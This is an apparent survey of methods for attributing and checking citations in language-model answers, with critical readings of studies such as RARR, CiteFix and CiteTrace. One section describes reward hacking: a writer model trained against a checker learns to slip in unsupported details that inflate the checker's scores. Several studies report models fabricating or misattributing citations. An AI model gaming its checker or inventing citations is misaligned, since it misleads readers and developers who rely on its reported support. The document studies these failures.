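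Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of abstaining unless the evidence passes several checks. In their procedure, the Tribunal, two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and software checks that the quotations are exact. Another call, the auditor, assesses what each quotation establishes without being given the side it was meant to support. Software then derives a verdict from the quotations that survive, or abstains.

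The Tribunal was correct in 77–81% of the cases it decided, but it abstained on almost half of the 300 claims, so it got only 153–164 right, compared with 186 for the single small judge. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise raised the total to 195, although this also overturned 4–5% of the judge's correct verdicts. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196, at a similar cost and with a much simpler setup.

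### When the writer and the checker share blind spots

A second checker helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the example of 100 sentences, a second checker that also catches 80% would then reduce the expected number of bad sentences from 2 to 0.4, but the number stays at 2 if it misses the same ones. It also helps if a checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, because a model that misread "to rail traffic in 1931 and to cars in 1934" while writing may misread it again while checking.

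Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater between accurate models and between models that share a developer or base architecture. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). By chance, they would do so about one third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

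Using a judge from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee independence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, an auditor from another model family made the Tribunal's verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the single judge. In *L-MARS* (2025), a system for legal questions, judges from two developers agreed well on 57 citations (kappa 0.68), but a blinded human check of 65 examples fell below the standard the researchers had set in advance. Models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

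Self-checking can still be better than no checking. In CaLM, the average score on QAMPARI rose from 19.8 to 22.0 when GPT-3.5 Turbo verified its own answers, and was 23.7 with a separate 13-billion-parameter verifier. In VeriCite, on a sample of 200 questions, Llama-3-8B reached a citation F1 of 73.0 when it checked its own statements, 79.2 when DeepSeek-R1 checked them and 80.1 when TRUE did. The lower score with Llama could be because it misses the same errors when checking that it makes when writing, or because it is a weaker checker in general.

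### Training a writer against its checker

A checker's mistakes do more damage if its verdicts serve as the reward in training, as in DR Tulu. Leung and colleagues warn that accepting too many bad citations rewards the writer for producing the kind that gets through, and that rejecting too many good ones may teach the writer to hedge or cite less.

The weakness on partial support suggests how the first danger could arise in practice. A writer could learn to attach an unsupported detail to a supported fact, such as "built by local volunteers" in "The Harlow Bridge, built by local volunteers, opened to cars in 1934 [A]". If the checker treats this as full support, the reward favours adding details whether or not the source supports them.

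The checker's scores would not reveal the problem, because they would rise as the writing model learned to exploit the checker. ALCE's experiment with four answers showed a milder form of this inflation, without any training. Leung and colleagues also cite research in which improvements under a weak judge did not carry over to stronger ones. A developer who trains with one checker therefore needs a different checker, or human judges, for the final test. Human judges are safer because models often share errors.

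### What is left for the reader

Even after a good automatic check, 2 of the 83 accepted sentences in the example are unsupported, and only a reader who opens the sources can find them. How often readers do so is hard to infer from studies of checking. Slobodkin and colleagues found that short citations save time, but they asked participants to judge support, so their results don't show how often readers choose to check.

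Designers can at least reduce the effort of checking. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue against showing a fixed selection of evidence, which may contain too little or too much. Their system ranks all the candidate sentences so a reader can start at the top and stop when satisfied.

The best version picks one sentence at a time, taking into account those already chosen. For the claim "The bridge with a 412-metre main span opened to cars in 1934", it might first pick the sentence with the date. It should then pick the sentence about the span ahead of a second source for the date. With GPT-4o, this approach put a sufficient set of sentences at the top, with no superfluous ones among them, for 62.9% of 1,000 claims. Ranking all the sentences in one pass did so for 56.2%.

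In a user study, five people with a background in computer science checked 100 claims under both arrangements:

| | Ranked evidence | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

Most of the difference came from claims people could not reach a decision on, probably because the fixed selection left out something they needed. With ranked evidence, they could keep reading. The study is small, but the gap is wide. People read only slightly more than the 1.88 sentences they needed on average.

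Showing readers the evidence may also be safer than showing them a model's explanation of its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing, and retrieved passages were a safer aid than explanations.

Ranking sentences helps least when none of them supports the claim, which is the case a support check most needs to catch. The reader then has to read the whole list or give up without knowing whether the support was further down. Alt and colleagues excluded claims that annotators had marked as lacking enough information, because a ranking can't be scored without known evidence.

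## Finding sources for a finished answer, and how the two orders compare

Post-hoc grounding starts from a finished answer. Suppose a model without any documents writes, "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1931. Its main span is 412 metres. Volunteers painted it in 1950." A full system then works as follows:

1. It splits the draft into claims and restores missing context, as a support checker does.
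2. It turns each claim into one or more search queries.
3. It compares each claim with the passages it finds.
4. It attaches a source to each claim that has support.
5. It revises, deletes or flags the other claims.

If the search finds passages A and B, the system links the claim about the span to passage B. Passage A contradicts the claim about cars, so the system changes 1931 to 1934. If no page mentions the volunteers, the system has to decide whether to keep the sentence about them.

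When sources are found after the answer is written, their existence is as easy to guarantee as it is with numbered passages, because the links come from search results. As Wallat and colleagues point out, a source found afterwards doesn't show what the draft relied on. But a revision can rely on such a source. The corrected year, 1934, comes from passage A, for example.

### Revising the draft

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind around Google's PaLM model. PaLM reads the draft and writes questions that cover its claims, such as "When did the Harlow Bridge open to cars?" For each question, the system searches the web and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the draft with the answer implied by the evidence. If they differ, it edits the draft with as few changes as possible. The system rejects very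 large edits and finally lists up to five pieces of evidence.

An editor could get a perfect support score by replacing the whole answer with a retrieved page. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

preservation = I × max(1 − edit distance / length of the draft, 0)

Here, I is 1 if human judges say the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. The edit distance counts changed characters. Correcting 1931 to 1934 in "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1931." changes one character of 41, so the sentence scores 0.98.

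The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model that received the same evidence. Support is the percentage of sentences that human judges found fully supported:

| Type of draft | Support before editing | Support after RARR | Intent kept by RARR | Support after EFEC | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 51.7 | 6.0 |
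| Replies in a dialogue | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 |

EFEC gained more support partly by dropping sentences, which left fewer claims to support. RARR kept the drafts largely intact, but more than half of their sentences still lacked full support. One reason is that RARR edits only when the evidence contradicts the draft, so a claim about volunteers stays if the evidence doesn't mention them. The researchers acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it cannot source, including invented ones.

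The answers did not need drastic changes to be fully supported. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, the preservation score was still 88%. PaLM is an old model, and a current one would probably come closer to that result. But any system that keeps whatever the evidence doesn't contradict will keep some unsupported claims.

Revision can also add errors. One draft correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. The bridge answer could go wrong in the same way if the draft said that cars and trains first crossed "in the same year", because correcting the date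 would make that phrase false. After revising a claim, a system therefore needs to check the sentences that depend on it.

### Writing the answer again

A system can have the model write a new draft instead of editing a faulty one. In *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used each sentence of the draft as a search query on Wikipedia. A language model then used the retrieved passages to label the sentence factual or nonfactual. If any sentence was labelled nonfactual, the answering model wrote a new answer using its old one, a list of the faulty claims and the relevant passages. The system repeated this up to a fixed number of times. From the second draft onwards, the system therefore retrieves sources before it generates an answer.

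The labels do not establish that the passages support a sentence, because under the prompt the checking model should answer "nonfactual" only if the sentence contains errors. A sentence about volunteers could therefore pass even if the passages contained nothing about them, and the system might then cite a passage that doesn't support it. The researchers acknowledge that the check depends partly on the checking model's existing knowledge.

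They also measured how well a claim works as a search query. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, rewrote 1,000 Wikipedia passages as claims, and the system used each claim to search 64 million passages. The original passage was among the top ten results for 76.8% of text-davinci-003's claims and 60.9% of GPT-4's. When other supporting passages were counted too, with GPT-4 as judge, the top ten contained support for 78.2% and 75.7% of the claims. In samples of 100, people found that the original passages supported 90% and 94% of the claims, so most of the shortfall came from the search. Post-hoc grounding is therefore also limited by retrieval, because a true claim can be left without a source when the search misses it.

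Li and colleagues report that their system, which searches for sources after the model has answered, got 69.45% of 2,000 questions right, compared with 61.35% when the model retrieved passages first. The task was to choose between two supplied answers, one of which was wrong, so rejecting the first choice left only the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer answers that the model writes itself. Asking the model to reason step by step, without any documents, gave 68.55%, and the difference from the full system is small enough to be chance. The system's checker also reasoned step by step, so the improvement over retrieving first may not come from searching afterwards.

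### Repairing only the citations

If an answer's text is sound but its citation markers are wrong, a system can change the markers alone. Qian and colleagues call their version Generate-then-Refine. A model first reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer with inline citations. A second model, the refiner, then reads each statement with the passages and outputs only the numbers of the passages that the statement should cite, so it cannot alter the wording.

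To create training data, the researchers tested every combination of passages for each statement with an entailment classifier. The number of combinations grows quickly, to more than a million with 20 passages, and *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) gives this kind of growth as one reason finding citations afterwards is hard. A system that scores each source separately can miss a claim that needs two sources together, such as the date of the coup in the Congolese capital. The refiner learns to predict the right combination, so it doesn't have to try them all.

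Training on cited answers had lowered Llama-3-8B's citation F1 on ASQA to 55.7, and the refiner raised it to 71.1. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 49.6 to 74.2, while recall rose from 63.6 to 68.3. The same classifier prepared the training data and scored the results, so the researchers repeated part of the test with GPT-3.5 as judge. On four sets of answers, precision rose by 4–10 points when scored by GPT-3.5 and by 12–17 when scored by the classifier. The improvement seems real but smaller than in the main results.

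The researchers also tried a cruder repair, removing all the markers and adding new ones wherever a statement shared enough wording with a passage. With one measure of overlap, this raised recall from 29.0 to 42.3 for Llama-2-7B, which cited poorly, but lowered it from 74.6 to 65.4 for Llama-3-8B, which already cited well.

#### Matching facts to passages while the answer streams

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes citation repair in a system built at Amazon. The researchers audited the facts that readers could not verify from the cited sources. For one model, about 80% of these facts were in another document that the system had retrieved, so most were citation errors rather than inventions. The researchers describe these errors as failures to cite the document that the model had used, but the audit showed only that another document contained the fact, not where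 the model got it.

CiteFix cuts the answer into stretches of text that end in citations. If a stretch has two citations, the system replaces them with the two retrieved documents most similar to it. The simplest measure of similarity counts shared words. Another adds a little weight for how well the document matches the user's question:

score = 0.8 × word match with the claim + 0.2 × retrieval score for the question

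The researchers compared these methods on 50 questions. The changes are relative to the same model's results without repair, and nine out of ten facts took no longer than the time shown:

| Method | Change in correctly cited facts | Time per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and match with the question | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| Similarity of meaning, standard model | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
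| Similarity of meaning, trained for the task | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| Language model chooses the document | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

The methods that need the least computation did nearly as well as the best one and better than a language model, but the sample is small. The main accuracy score marks each question right or wrong, and most of its published changes are multiples of about 2.6%. This fits a baseline of 38 correct questions out of 50, so the largest gain for this model, 15.8%, would be six questions. The choice of method also depends on the model, since the second method in the table made one of the other models clearly worse.

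Because CiteFix keeps the number of citations fixed, it can't add a missing second source or reject a false claim. The false sentence "The bridge opened to cars in 1931" keeps its citation because all seven of its words, including the year, appear in passage A, giving it the highest possible word match.

### Locating the source when a reader asks

A system can also wait to look for sources until a reader wants to check something. In LAQuer, by Hirsch and colleagues, the reader highlights a phrase in the answer. The system rewrites the phrase as a sentence that makes sense alone, and a language model copies out the supporting words from the sources. If the copied words don't match a source exactly, the system searches for the closest text, and if that fails, it prompts the model again, up to five times.

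The researchers applied this to ordinary text without citations and to text from select-first generation. The table sets the results beside the support scores from their human check of full documents and selected spans. Lengths exclude common words such as "the":

| Text and method | Length before | Length after | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ordinary | 1,682 words | 32 words | 91.5% | 39.0% |
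| Summaries, select-first | 33 words | 15 words | 54.3% | 31.6% |
| Answers, ordinary | 4,637 words | 38 words | 90.9% | 59.5% |
| Answers, select-first | 43 words | 17 words | 53.6% | 50.2% |

"Before" means the complete source documents for ordinary text and the selected spans for select-first text. The method greatly reduces the amount of reading, but it often removes context needed to confirm the fact. In one example, it found the issues raised at a confirmation hearing but left out that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

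### Grounding checks from cloud companies

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell checks that developers can add to an existing system. All three checks compare a text with sources that the developer supplies, so they do not search for sources.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that accepts any text, including text written by a person, and up to 200 pieces of source material. It treats each sentence as one claim and returns citations for the claims it finds supported, along with a score from 0 to 1 for the whole text. A sentence that is only partly supported gets no citation. In one example, the sources name Kate Winslet as a star of *Titanic*, but the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation. Google promises a response in under 500 milliseconds.

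Another example on the page shows why developers should test such a service. It cites the second of two source texts for the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997, but only the first text gives the release date. The second gives the date of the sinking in 1912. The mistake may be in the documentation and not in the service.

Amazon's version scores the response as a whole and does not attach citations. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, developers set minimum scores for grounding and for relevance to the question. The service can block responses that fall below either minimum, or just report the scores. The default "Classic" tier lowers the score for any information that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, so it is stricter than the AIS test of support. The other tier, "Standard", allows for reasoning and conversational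 phrasing.

Microsoft's service also rewrites text that the source does not support. In Microsoft's example, the draft gives the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, and the service corrects it to v2.2, the version in the source. This is RARR's revision step with the evidence already supplied. Microsoft supports the feature only for English.

### A direct comparison of the two orders

Saxena and colleagues compared citing during generation with citing afterwards on four datasets. For each approach, they tested a prompt without retrieval, a version with retrieval, a model trained for citation, and an "advanced" method. The advanced methods were Chain-of-Thought Citation, which has the model reason before it cites, and Citation-Enhanced Generation. Every method used Llama-3.1-8B except CiteBART, a specialised model.

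They measured precision and recall against a fixed list of correct citations and called the harmonic mean of the two "correctness". "Coverage" is supposed to be the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. On ALCE, the advanced post-hoc method had 42% correctness and 75% coverage, compared with 21% and 37% for the advanced method that cites during generation. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, citing during generation had 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. The post-hoc method had 77% and 74%, although its correctness is listed as 75% in the paper's text.

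The researchers therefore recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing during generation where precision matters most. They give the same advice in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract. The results don't support such a general recommendation, for several reasons.

The advanced methods differ in much more than timing. Citation-Enhanced Generation searches for each claim and checks it, while Chain-of-Thought Citation is a different procedure altogether. The two versions with plain retrieval are a closer match:

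| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

In this comparison, citing during generation had higher correctness on three of the four datasets, while citing afterwards always had higher coverage. The large lead in correctness for citing afterwards on ALCE almost disappears.

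The meaning of coverage is also unclear. By the published definitions, coverage and recall should be nearly equal, but the advanced method that cites during generation has 88% recall and 27% coverage on FEVER. On REASONS, a set of scientific citations, one method has 2% recall and 95% coverage. In practice, coverage may count the sentences that have any citation, or recall may leave out uncited claims.

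The answer could reverse the FEVER result. If 27% is the true share of correct citations that the method found, then its precision of 100% gives a correctness of

2 × 1.00 × 0.272 / (1.00 + 0.272) = 0.43

The same calculation gives 0.78 for the post-hoc method. Citing during generation would then be far behind instead of ahead.

On ALCE, the post-hoc prompt *without* retrieval reached 88% correctness and perfect precision, more than twice the score of any method with retrieval. A model that cites from memory is unlikely to outperform one that has the sources, so this result probably reflects the scoring or how the researchers adapted the dataset. Each of the four datasets was designed for one approach, and the researchers converted it for the other. For FEVER, for example, the post-hoc methods attached a citation to a fixed claim, while the other methods also had to write the statement.

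#### Why it does not test retrieving first

On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing during generation and from 21% to 67% for citing afterwards. Access to sources helped both approaches, so these gains do not show that retrieval has to come before writing.

The post-hoc condition does not clearly reverse the order either. For the versions with plain retrieval, the researchers added search and reranking before the prompt in both approaches, so the model may have seen the passages before it wrote. Their basic post-hoc prompt asks the model to answer and then insert citations in one response, which is close to ordinary inline citation. A cleaner test would use the same model, passages and support checker throughout, and vary only whether the model sees the passages before it writes.

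Human judges did favour the post-hoc methods. They found every claim backed by its sources in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of the others. They found fabricated or unlisted citations in 37% of post-hoc responses and 41% of the others. These are averages across methods and datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of timing any better.

### How the trade-offs differ

Post-hoc grounding is a poor way to find what an answer leaves out. Suppose the Harlow Bridge closed to cars last year, after the model's training ended. The model writes that the bridge opened in 1934, the search confirms it, and the reader learns nothing about the closure. Searching for the user's question before writing is more likely to find the closure, though the model might still leave it out. Retrieving first can also cause omissions, as the CAGE map probably did for GPT-5.5.

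The search can also be one-sided, because a query that repeats the draft's claim tends to find pages that support it. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example of a draft claiming that California produces more peaches than any other state. Searching for that sentence found an article that supported it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article in which the answer was South Carolina. Turning claims into neutral questions reduces the problem. A retrieve-first system usually has a neutral query already, because it searches before there is an answer to confirm, but it loses this advantage if the user's question contains the mistake.

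Only systems that change finished text risk altering its intended meaning. RARR limits this risk by making small edits. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that rewrites its draft after a search, kept the original intent in only 21–40% of cases in the same tests, though Google had not designed it to preserve text. Deleting a claim can also distort an answer, for example if the claim was an exception to the sentence before it. Retrieve-first systems have no earlier text to distort, but they can misrepresent a source.

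#### Delay and cost

Suppose a search takes one second, writing takes five, and checking and revising take three. A retrieve-first system without a checker shows its first word after one second. A post-hoc system can show its first word at once, but that text is unchecked, and the corrected version is ready only after nine seconds. If the system holds the answer back until then, the reader sees nothing for nine seconds.

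Showing text before the check finishes is also a problem for commercial services. AWS warns that its service may mark a streamed response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. CiteFix mostly avoids this problem because it changes only the citation markers, and its fastest methods take about 15 milliseconds per fact.

The number of model calls depends more on the amount of checking than on the order. RARR needs one call for the draft, three to generate questions, one agreement check for each question and one call for each edit. With six questions and one edit, that makes 11 calls and six searches. Citation-Enhanced Generation checks every claim in every draft, so n claims and T rewrites take up to

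(n + 1) × (T + 1)

calls, or 12 for three claims and two rewrites. Plain inline citation takes one. But retrieve-first systems become expensive too when they add checks, and VeriCite also needs up to 12 calls.

#### Models that developers cannot change

Post-hoc grounding needs only the text, so it works for closed models and even human writing. Developers can also retrieve first with a closed model by putting passages into its prompt, which reduces this advantage. Constrained decoding and special training usually require control of the model, as do post-hoc methods that trace an answer through hidden states or attention, although *C²-Cite* notes that these post-hoc methods work with models that have had no special training.

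### Designs that use both orders

Many of these systems combine the two orders. Generate-then-Refine and CiteFix retrieve first, let the model cite as it writes, and correct the citations afterward. Their repairs can use only the passages that the first search found, so they can't provide a valid citation for a claim that none of those passages supports.

LAQuer can add a later step to select-first generation. When a reader highlights a fact, the system searches only the spans it chose for that sentence before writing. Hirsch and colleagues found that this made the prompts for locating evidence about ten times shorter than for ordinary text. But the narrow search also accounts for some of the low support scores, because the system could not recover context missing from the chosen spans. A better design would search the spans first and return to the full documents if the spans were not enough.

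A fuller combination could also search for new evidence. The system would retrieve passages for the user's question, write an answer from them, and check each sentence against its citations. For any claim that failed, it would run a second search with a neutral question, then revise or delete the claim. It would then check the revised sentences and any others that depend on them. The first search could supply content that a draft from memory would omit, and the second could find evidence that the first missed because the user's question was too broad. The support checker's results would still determine which claims stay, so its mistakes would carry over into the final answer.

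## Citations in search assistants and research agents

A search assistant, such as ChatGPT with web search, usually has one model that searches, reads the results and writes the answer. A research agent divides this work, so one model may search, another take notes, and a third write a long report from the notes. The system retrieves sources before it writes, but the model that writes the report may never read them.

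Suppose the note-taker reads in passage A that Harlow Bridge opened only to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1934, but writes just "Harlow Bridge: opened 1931 [A]." The note is true, but a writer asked about cars may turn it into "The bridge opened to cars in 1931 [A]." The writer can't find the right year because it sees only the note and not passage A.

### CiteTrace: 761,495 citations from search assistants

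CiteTrace is the dataset behind *Verified Misguidance*. In March and April 2026, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from five companies. They chose communities on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and home repair, where good answers need expertise and businesses have an interest in what the answers recommend. They told the models to search and answer accurately, but gave no instructions about citations.

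The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages themselves and could score 761,495 of the citations. GPT-4o-mini compared each cited sentence with its page and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The sentence drops a qualifier or widens the claim | 7.1% |
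| Contradicted | The page supports the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has only related material | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

The study counts the last two labels as failures, which gives its headline failure rate of 30.6%. In four fifths of these failures, the judge could not find the claim on the page, although the abstract describes the citations as distorting their sources. Sentences that drop a qualifier or reverse the page's conclusion, which most people would call distortions, count as passes. Accepting only the "supported" label would raise the failure rate to 38.8%.

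The researchers scored each citation's type of source from 1 to 5, using a grid of ten subjects and six kinds of publisher. On medicine, a government page gets 5 and a personal blog gets 1. On programming, a forum gets 5. Marks of 1 or 2 count as failures, and 27.1% of citations failed. The grid rates kinds of publisher rather than individual pages, so a specialist's tutorial on image recognition failed because it was a blog.

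The published shares imply that about 53% of citations failed at least one of the study's three criteria. (The third, whether the page's purpose suits the question, had a failure rate of only 5.1%.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer, and 13.1% of its citations failed the comparison with the page. At least one citation failed in 62.9% of its answers. If failures occurred at random, that figure would be about 83% (1 − 0.869^12.7). Part of the gap arises because answers differ in length, but failures probably also cluster, so a reader who finds one bad citation has reason to check the others in the same answer.

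### Why models that did well on one measure did badly on the other

Models with few unsupported sentences tended to cite less suitable sources:

| Model | Sentence not supported | Unsuitable type of source | Cites official bodies | Cites blogs or social media | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 89.5% |
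| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 89.7% |

Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the companies' search systems. Models from the same company cite a similar mix of sources, whatever their size. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half as many unsupported sentences as the other Perplexity model but cited unsuitable sources just as often, which suggests that choosing a page and using it well are separate skills.

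The companies' search systems can explain why GPT-5 cites government pages and Claude cites blogs, but not why better sources should go with less support. Two features of the scoring may contribute to the lower support.

A blog post often answers a question in one sentence that a model can paraphrase, while an official page may give only the data. In one example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 had not died, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply 99.4% survival. The judge labelled the sentence "fabricated" and the researchers present it as invented content, although the arithmetic would be acceptable under the AIS test of support.

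The researchers also extracted cited sentences differently for different companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences of the answer before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they used the "cited_text" field. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, this field holds up to 150 characters of the cited content, so its words come from the page rather than Claude's answer. If the researchers compared those words with the page, Claude's score mostly measures whether the page contains text that was copied from it. In one published example, Claude's "cited sentence" does match the page word for word. But the paper describes the field as part of the answer, so it is unclear what the judge compared.

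The trade-off also appears without Claude. Among the three companies with the two-sentence method, Perplexity had fewer unsupported sentences than OpenAI (28.2% against 43.8%) but more unsuitable sources (30.5% against 11.7%). Three companies are too few to show that fewer unsupported sentences generally come with more unsuitable sources.

The abstract also reports that differences between companies explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality, but that figure covers only the variance between the ten models. From the published totals, differences between models account for about 8% of all variation in the support scores and about 4% in the suitability scores. Most of the variation is between citations from the same model, so the choice of company matters less than the abstract suggests.

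### Missing pages and a single judge

Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages. Websites, especially forums and blogs, often blocked their software, which also could not read PDFs. They call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs often make poor sources. But many of the missing PDFs came from official bodies and research journals, and the study gives forums its top mark for programming. Including the missing pages could therefore have raised or lowered the rate of unsuitable sources.

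The researchers also fetched the pages separately from the models' own searches. If a page had changed in the meantime, or part of it failed to load, the judge would label a well-supported sentence "fabricated", which would raise the 30.6% figure.

One small model produced all the labels. It agreed well with human annotators on average (kappa 0.86 for support, on 200 citations), but it could still make a consistent mistake, such as rejecting calculations, that would lower some models' scores more than others'.

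### Medicine, law and finance

Citations on medicine, law and finance came from unsuitable sources 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. The difference is partly due to the scoring grid, which is stricter on those three subjects. A page about cooking, shopping or careers can't be rated unsuitable, because the lowest mark it can get is 3.

Models can reach the same conclusion with citations of very different quality. When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that ordinary supplements contain very little. According to the judge, none of the citations from the two Claude models failed, but every one from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini did. Each model gave only one to ten citations, too few to rank the models. Seo and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of medical references by Kevin Wu and colleagues, in which up to 90% of answers were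 not fully supported by their sources.

The rate of dead links also varies by subject. Rao and colleagues describe healthcare as a problem for all three models they tested on expert questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17.4% in healthcare and 9.4% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was slightly higher in healthcare, at 5.3% against 4.2%. But GPT-5.1 did better in healthcare than overall, at 7.1% against 8.5%. These tests sort questions by subject but don't show what happens when doctors or lawyers use the answers at work, where they might recognise a bad source or might be too busy to open it.

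### Research agents: working links, weaker support

Research agents have some of the same weaknesses as simpler systems. The agents in the planting test chose between sources no more reliably than their base model, and Google's research agent invented more web addresses than any other system it was compared with.

Researchers often test agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level questions from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models questions from this set and from BrowseComp, another benchmark. Software extracted each citation and fetched the page. It then tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

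| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who follows a link will therefore usually reach a real page on the right subject, as they would from the false sentence about the Harlow Bridge.

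The method probably makes support look somewhat worse than it is. It judges each citation separately, so if a claim needs two sources, both citations fail. It also assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not apply to all of them. The sample also seems small. The study lists 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30, because the published shares of questions that produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth.

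#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. With at most two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. With up to 150, the share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. At every setting, links worked and pages were on topic in over 92% of cases.

The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have too much material. The kind of claims models make may also change. After two searches, a model can report little more than what a page or two states, but after 150 it is more likely to compare and combine sources. This scoring method penalizes claims that rest on several pages. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, more retrieval gives the model more facts but doesn't ensure that it attributes each one to the right source.

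#### Good reports with poor citations

An agent can write a good report that cites almost nothing. *DREAM* (2026) compares three open-source agents on DeepResearch Bench and two other sets of questions. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest for accuracy, coverage, reasoning and writing, but only 4.78 out of 100 for citations, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a source. In Onweller and colleagues' test, where the prompt required a citation format, the same model produced cited reports for 93.3% of questions. The software and instructions around a model can evidently determine whether it cites at all.

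*DRACO* (Zhong et al., 2026) grades reports on accuracy, completeness, presentation and citation quality. Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, lists overall scores of 46.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.9% for a version of OpenAI Deep Research, but these totals don't show how well either one cites. *DRACO* reports that Perplexity's agent came first in every category, including citations. That ranking needs outside confirmation because the 100 tasks came from Perplexity's own users and, as the HBS AI Institute notes, Perplexity employees were among the authors. According to Steel.dev, the choice of grading model also strongly affects the scores.

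Results from different benchmarks are also hard to combine because they differ in settings, model versions and definitions, as *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns. *CompareDR* (2026) usefully separates the judge's verdict on whether the original citation supports a claim from its verdict on whether the claim is true. Extra sources may count only towards the second verdict.

### Tracing an error back through the chain

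In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify which model in the chain went wrong, which scores for a finished report don't show. They tested the three systems that led DeepResearch Bench's open-source ranking in May 2026. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, so a high rank evidently does not require good citations.

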